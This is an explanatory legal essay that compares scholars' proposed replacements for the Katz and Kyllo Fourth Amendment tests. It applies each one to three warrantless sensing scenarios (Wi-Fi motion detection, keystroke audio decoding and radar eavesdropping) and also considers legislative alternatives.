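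One way to limit private snooping is to control the equipment. German law bans everyday objects that conceal a means of secretly recording speech or images. In 2017 the country's telecoms regulator applied the ban to My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an unsecured Bluetooth connection, and told parents to destroy their dolls. The regulator could act without catching a stranger listening. But the ban would not stop a shop from selling a router that detects movement, because the router records neither speech nor images.

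## Which tests have been proposed instead, and what would each decide?

American scholars have proposed several replacements for the *Katz* test and for *Kyllo*'s condition about public use. Three cases show how they differ. In the first, police parked outside a house use its Wi-Fi signals to detect someone moving around inside. In the second, an officer at the next café table uses a phone to record the sound of a suspect typing, and software reconstructs the email from the recording. In the third, police across the street aim a radar at an office window and recover the conversation from a meeting inside. In each case, the technique works, and the police have no warrant and touch nothing.

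### Restoring an earlier balance

Courts may already be following one of the proposals without naming it. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that judges tighten the rules when a new tool makes evidence much easier for police to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. Judges make this *equilibrium-adjustment* to restore the balance of power that existed before the change.

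Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero", in which neither police nor criminals have any tools. An officer there would have to enter a house to learn how warm it was, so *Kyllo* took away a power that the thermal imager had added. With cars, the adjustment favoured the police. Smugglers once had to carry contraband in a sack or a wagon, where other people could often see it. By the end of the 1920s about 80 per cent of American families owned a car, and a bootlegger could lock the whisky in the boot. Courts let police search cars without a warrant, which restored some of the power they had lost.

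The main difficulty is choosing which earlier balance to restore. Slobogin (2011) pointed out in *An Original Take on Originalism* that heat in the eighteenth century came from fires, and anyone on the road could see the smoke. A judge trying to restore colonial conditions should therefore have allowed the scan of Danny Kyllo's house. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) that the baseline can be any time before the technology arrived. He cited *Jones*, the car-tracking case, in which one opinion looked back to 1791 and another to the "pre-computer age", though both found a search. He conceded that judges can pick different baselines and that his theory "frames the debate" without always showing which side should win.

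Matthew Tokson (2026), reviewing Kerr's latest book in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, calls Kerr's theory "virtually unfalsifiable" as a description of the cases, because a court that keeps an old rule and a court that replaces it can both be said to follow the theory. His best example is *Carpenter*. Kerr acknowledges that phone records let police follow people around the clock, as no team of officers could, but he thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to protect the records because the locations were too imprecise. Tokson objects that the book doesn't specify how precise they would have to be. If the theory's inventor can accept that a technology greatly expands police power and still decline to adjust the rule, the theory will not do much to constrain a judge.

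### Weighing several factors

Tokson would build on *Carpenter* instead. He studied later cases and found that lower courts focused on how revealing the data was, how much of it there was and whether the person had disclosed it voluntarily. He proposes weighing these three factors for any new technique, with none of them decisive.

He is wary of giving much weight to voluntary disclosure, because people can in theory avoid almost any technology. But a disabled person who lives far from a bus stop may have no real alternative to a ride-sharing app. The same reasoning would help a household that needs a router.

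Two judges could easily weigh the three factors differently. Tokson accepts that balancing is less concrete than comparing a new technique with an old one, but he thinks a very clear rule can still protect privacy badly. He adds that the law already makes allowances for officers who face unsettled questions, for example by admitting evidence they gathered in good faith. Such allowances help the officers more than the people they searched.

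Slabu (2026) proposes a longer list in *Modern Privacy, Outdated Doctrine*, a comment in the *Washington Law Review Online*. Her four factors are how intrusive the technology is, whether it allows observation without direct physical access, how extensive or continuous the surveillance is, and how available the technology is to the public. The second factor suits remote sensing well, since all three cases involve observation without direct physical access. The fourth brings back the problem Justice Stevens identified in *Kyllo*, although the other three could outweigh it. Her list, like Justice Alito's in *Chatrie*, decides little until someone assigns weights to the factors.

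### More justification for more intrusion

Present law jumps from requiring no justification to requiring a warrant. In his 2007 book *Privacy at Risk*, Slobogin proposes a scale instead, on which the justification police need is roughly proportionate to the intrusion. Street policing provides a precedent. Since 1968, officers have been able to stop and frisk someone on reasonable suspicion, which is less than probable cause, partly because a pat-down intrudes less than a full search. Slobogin would measure intrusiveness partly with surveys like the one he ran with Schumacher in 1993.

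This *proportionality* principle suits sensors whose output ranges from a sign that someone is home to a full transcript of speech. A judge could treat a single motion reading as less intrusive than ransacking a house but still subject to regulation. The standard objection is that courts would defer to police case by case. In 1974 the law professor Anthony Amsterdam predicted that a sliding scale would produce "more slide than scale". A few fixed levels of justification would reduce that risk.

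More seriously, a scale that required only reasonable suspicion for a motion reading, because it reveals little, would weaken the protection homes already have. Under *Karo*, police need a warrant to find out electronically whether an object is inside a house. The scale would also abandon Justice Scalia's position that every detail of a home is intimate.

Tokson describes a related use of lighter requirements, for techniques that reveal little about any one person but are dangerous when a government uses them on everyone, such as identifying anonymous internet users. Police might have to record a specific suspicion before using them, or submit to a judge's oversight, but would not need a full warrant. Checking every house in a town for movement from a van would be one such technique, although *Karo* suggests that each reading already requires more than these lighter steps.

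### A rule against rummaging

The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson starts from the searches that angered Americans before independence. In *Wilkes v. Wood* (1763), the king's messengers were looking for whoever had written an attack on George III. They had a smith open the locks in John Wilkes's house and filled a sack with his papers. The messengers had a warrant, but an English court still awarded Wilkes damages.

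Ferguson's test is whether police are seeking "otherwise secured information in an unparticularized or overbroad manner". A court would consider four harms: arbitrary power, a justified search that goes too far, intrusion on protected interests such as the security of the home, and the exposure of embarrassing information. He would add this test to *Katz* and the physical-intrusion test, so someone whose claim failed under it could still rely on the other two. His test would also apply to searches with a warrant.

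The proposal is strong against indiscriminate surveillance. Police who left a phone recording every table in a café, or kept a city's Wi-Fi signals in case they became useful, would be doing something close to filling the sack. It is weaker against narrow surveillance. If officers have good reason to think a fugitive is in a particular house, and the software reports only whether anyone is moving there, the inquiry is about as specific as it could be. The home is still a protected place, which counts under the third harm, but the case against the search then rests mostly on the home's special status.

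### What a private person may lawfully do

Other proposals would largely do without a constitutional theory of privacy. In *The Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment*, Baude and Stern (2016) propose that courts decide whether officials did something the law forbids private parties to do. If so, police would normally need a warrant. The relevant law includes property law, privacy torts, wiretapping statutes and anti-stalking laws. Baude and Stern argue that this test would be clearer than *Katz*, allow for differences between places and use legislatures' strengths in dealing with new technology.

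Justice Gorsuch named Baude and Stern's approach as a possible standard at a 2018 hearing about a rental car. Kerr doubted that an originalist should accept it, because it seemed to rest more on policy than on the Fourth Amendment's original meaning. Baude answered in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yes, the Positive Law Model of the Fourth Amendment is Originalist* that the model comes from what is known of founding-era law, and that its other arguments are for readers who are not originalists.

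Re (2016), in *The Positive Law Floor*, objects that government often needs stricter rules than private people do, because its capabilities, incentives and role in society are different. A neighbour who detects movement next door can gossip about it, but a police officer can combine the reading with tax and phone records and arrest someone. Re would therefore treat the law that binds private people as a minimum, to which courts could add.

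Many modern privacy statutes, like Washington's health-data law, bind companies but not individuals. To apply the model to these statutes, a court would also have to decide whether a police officer is more like a company or a private individual.

The proposed tests also differ in which law they apply. *The Illusory Promise of General Property Law* distinguishes a test based on the common law of 1791 from Baude and Stern's, which uses the law in force where and when police acted. D'Onfro and Epps (2023), in *The Fourth Amendment and General Law*, prefer general principles of private law, which would be the same in every state. They argue that this gives courts more structure than *Katz* while leaving them room to respond to change. Their approach also restores some of the judicial discretion that Baude and Stern wanted to remove.

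### Two simpler rules

A purely property-based test would be much narrower. Lower courts disagree about what the property test revived in *Jones* requires. Kerr reports that some apply trespass law as it stood in 1791 or 1868, or as modern legal summaries describe it, while others look only for physical intrusion. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that chalking a parked car's tyre was a search. If property were the only test, chalking a tyre would count as a search, but secretly transcribing a board meeting might not. Kerr avoids this result by treating physical intrusion as the easy part of search law and using *Katz* for technological equivalents.

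A property test could cover more if data belonged to the person it described, as Gorsuch argued about Chatrie's location history. That might help someone whose internet provider keeps a log of movement in their home, although it is harder to say who owns the reflection of a radio wave.

The smallest change would be to keep *Kyllo* but drop its condition that the device not be in general public use. Police would then need a warrant to use any sense-enhancing device that revealed something inside a home, however many people owned one. Slobogin regards the condition as unnecessary to the decision. He notes that it lets police look into homes with torches, binoculars and perhaps telescopes, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's promise to preserve the privacy that existed in 1791.

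The amended rule would still need an exception for ordinary tools such as torches. A court could exempt devices that show only what a passer-by would see unaided in daylight. This exemption would not cover any sensor that works through a wall.

### The three cases compared

The table shows whether police would be conducting a search that needs justification, on the most natural reading of each proposal.

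| Test | Movement in a home | Typing in a café | Meeting in an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium-adjustment | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| *Carpenter* factors | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Proportionality | Yes, but suspicion might be enough | Yes, with stronger grounds | Yes, with probable cause |
| Rummaging | If police scan widely | Possibly | Probably |
| Positive law | Depends on the state | Probably not | Yes |
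| Physical intrusion alone | No | No | No |
| Four factors | Probably, for now | Unclear | Probably |
| *Kyllo* without public use | Yes | Left to *Katz* | Left to *Katz* |

The tests agree most on the office meeting. Recovering the conversation exposes everything everyone said, a private eavesdropper would probably be committing a federal crime, and police without the radar would have had to plant a microphone or stand close enough to hear. If the last row leaves the case to *Katz*, the result should be the same, since the FBI there also overheard speech from outside. Only the physical-intrusion test gives a clear no, because Kerr's definition requires a physical object to touch or enter the protected space, and the radio waves that reach the glass hardly count as a physical object.

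The tests disagree about detecting movement in a home because the reading is brief and reveals little, but comes from the place the law protects most. Under the *Carpenter* factors, the small amount of data counts against the householder, while the location and the householder's lack of choice in disclosing the data count in their favour. A judge who used 1791 as the baseline for equilibrium-adjustment might say that candlelight and chimney smoke already showed when someone was home. But neither would show a person crossing a dark bedroom, so police can still learn more than they could then.

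The positive-law test could give different answers in different states because existing laws fit Wi-Fi sensing badly. A Californian might be able to sue a neighbour who used it, while a New Yorker might have no claim, so police could need a warrant for the same scan in California but not in New York.

Typing in the café is the hardest case. The federal wiretap statute probably doesn't cover key clicks, and a jury might not find it highly offensive to record sounds in a public room, so the positive-law model gives the typist little protection. The *Carpenter* factors favour the typist more, because the typist chose to sit there but not to share the email, and even a few lines of it are revealing. Under Slabu's factors, the officer's phone is as widely available as any device could be, but the software is not, so the result depends on which of them a court counts.

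Equilibrium-adjustment could support either side on typing, because technology has both increased and reduced what police can access. A prosecutor could argue that decoding keystrokes only restores access to the many messages that encryption has put out of reach. The better answer is that police never had a right to read private correspondence without a warrant. The Supreme Court held in 1878 that they needed one to open a sealed letter, and a draft email on a laptop is at least as private.

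### When the tool becomes cheap

Equilibrium-adjustment reverses the effect of *Kyllo*'s condition. If a sensor becomes cheap enough for police to use on anyone, their power has grown and protection should grow with it. Kerr notes in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that Justice Alito, in *Jones*, thought it important that tracking had become "relatively easy and cheap". The rummaging test works similarly, since low cost makes it practical to scan a whole street.

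Price has no direct role in Tokson's three factors, though police who pay less will usually collect more. It is also irrelevant to the physical intrusion test and to *Kyllo* without its "general public use" condition. Of the eight tests, only Slabu's includes public availability in a list of factors.

Two other proposals could still weaken indirectly as people get used to sensing. If surveys showed that people found a technique less intrusive, the proportionality test would require less justification for using it. Under the positive-law model, a jury might stop finding it highly offensive for people to sense their neighbours. Wiretapping statutes are less likely to weaken this way, because their wording stays the same until a legislature changes it.

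### What an officer could know in advance

The physical-intrusion test is the easiest to apply on the spot, since an officer knows whether a device is touching a wall. *Kyllo* without its condition is nearly as easy to apply to a house. The positive-law model would be clear for the meeting, because an officer can read the wiretap statute. But for the Wi-Fi scan, the officer would have to predict how a court would apply several laws not written with sensing in mind.

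The balancing tests would give officers little guidance until courts had decided a number of cases. Proportionality could give them more if judges or legislators published a schedule, for example one that required reasonable suspicion to infer that someone is present and a warrant to infer what they are saying.

Equilibrium-adjustment is mainly a guide for judges, and Kerr argues that the Supreme Court should generally refuse cases about a new technology until the technology, its use and its social effects have stabilised, because an early ruling is likely to be wrong. This advice is reasonable for a device that settles into a standard form, as the car did, but it is harder to follow when a new AI model can change what an old microphone reveals, as has happened with typing. If the justices wait for keystroke decoders to stop improving, they may wait a very long time, and lower courts will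 have to decide cases meanwhile.

### Capture or analysis?

The physical intrusion test applies only to the capture of a signal. The positive-law model also applies mostly to capture, because eavesdropping laws prohibit acquiring a conversation and seldom address running software on a lawfully held recording. *Kyllo*'s rule could cover the later analysis if a court decided that police "obtain" information about a home only when the AI model produces it.

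Under the *Carpenter* factors, a court can take analysis into account when it considers how revealing the data is. Tokson argues that machine learning has made records that contain no messages far more sensitive. But a court would still have to decide whether to judge a recording by the software available when police made it or when they analysed it. Equilibrium-adjustment supports using the later date, since police gain the new power only when the software exists. Under proportionality, a court could require only weak grounds for recording the clicks but probable cause for decoding them.

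Ferguson's second harm, a justified search that goes too far, applies most directly to reuse. Suppose police get a warrant to recover what was said at a meeting about bribery, then search the transcript for evidence of tax offences. Tokson praises Kerr's solution to the same problem in computer searches. Police may search an entire hard drive for evidence of the crime named in the warrant, but may not use evidence they find of other crimes. For sensor recordings, this rule would allow the radar to pick up everything but limit what police could use.

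### Leaving it to legislatures

Legislators can write rules before anyone brings a case, consult engineers and revise the rules when the facts change. They can also protect information whose constitutional status is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) cites a Senate report on the 1986 law that includes the Stored Communications Act. The senators feared that data held by computer companies might have "no constitutional privacy protection", so they added protection by statute. When the Research Service's report was published, no federal court seemed to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects people's conversations with chatbots, but police already appeared to be seeking warrants for some of those conversations under the Act.

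Drones are a more recent example. The Cato Institute's *Surveillance Takes Wing* argued that Congress and the states can require warrants without waiting for the Supreme Court. When Bentley reviewed drone laws for the *Hastings Law Journal*, about a third of states already required police to get a warrant before using a drone for a search or surveillance. Bentley warned that very broad limits block harmless and useful flights. A ban on sensing people through walls would likewise need an exception for firefighters looking for someone in a burning house.

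Britain's comparison with a microphone or camera inside the home shows that a statute can be precise without naming a device. Congress could require a warrant whenever police use a sensor or software to learn anything about people or speech inside a building that they could not perceive unaided from a lawful position. That would settle the first and third cases, and a separate clause on recovering text from keystrokes could settle the second. Officers could read the rule in advance, and it would apply regardless of the equipment's price.

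The main objection to relying on legislatures is that they respond to what voters notice. People can see and hear a drone over the garden, but a laptop receiving Wi-Fi signals looks like any other laptop. Statutes also go out of date, and Congress has not closed the wiretap law's gap for typing. Legislatures can also repeal the protections they pass, which is one reason to want a constitutional minimum as well.

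Under Baude and Stern's model, a statute could restrict the police without mentioning them. If a state made it illegal for neighbours to sense each other's movements through a wall, its police would normally need a warrant to do the same. A state that legalised such sensing to help companies sell motion detectors could remove the warrant requirement without its legislators voting on police powers.
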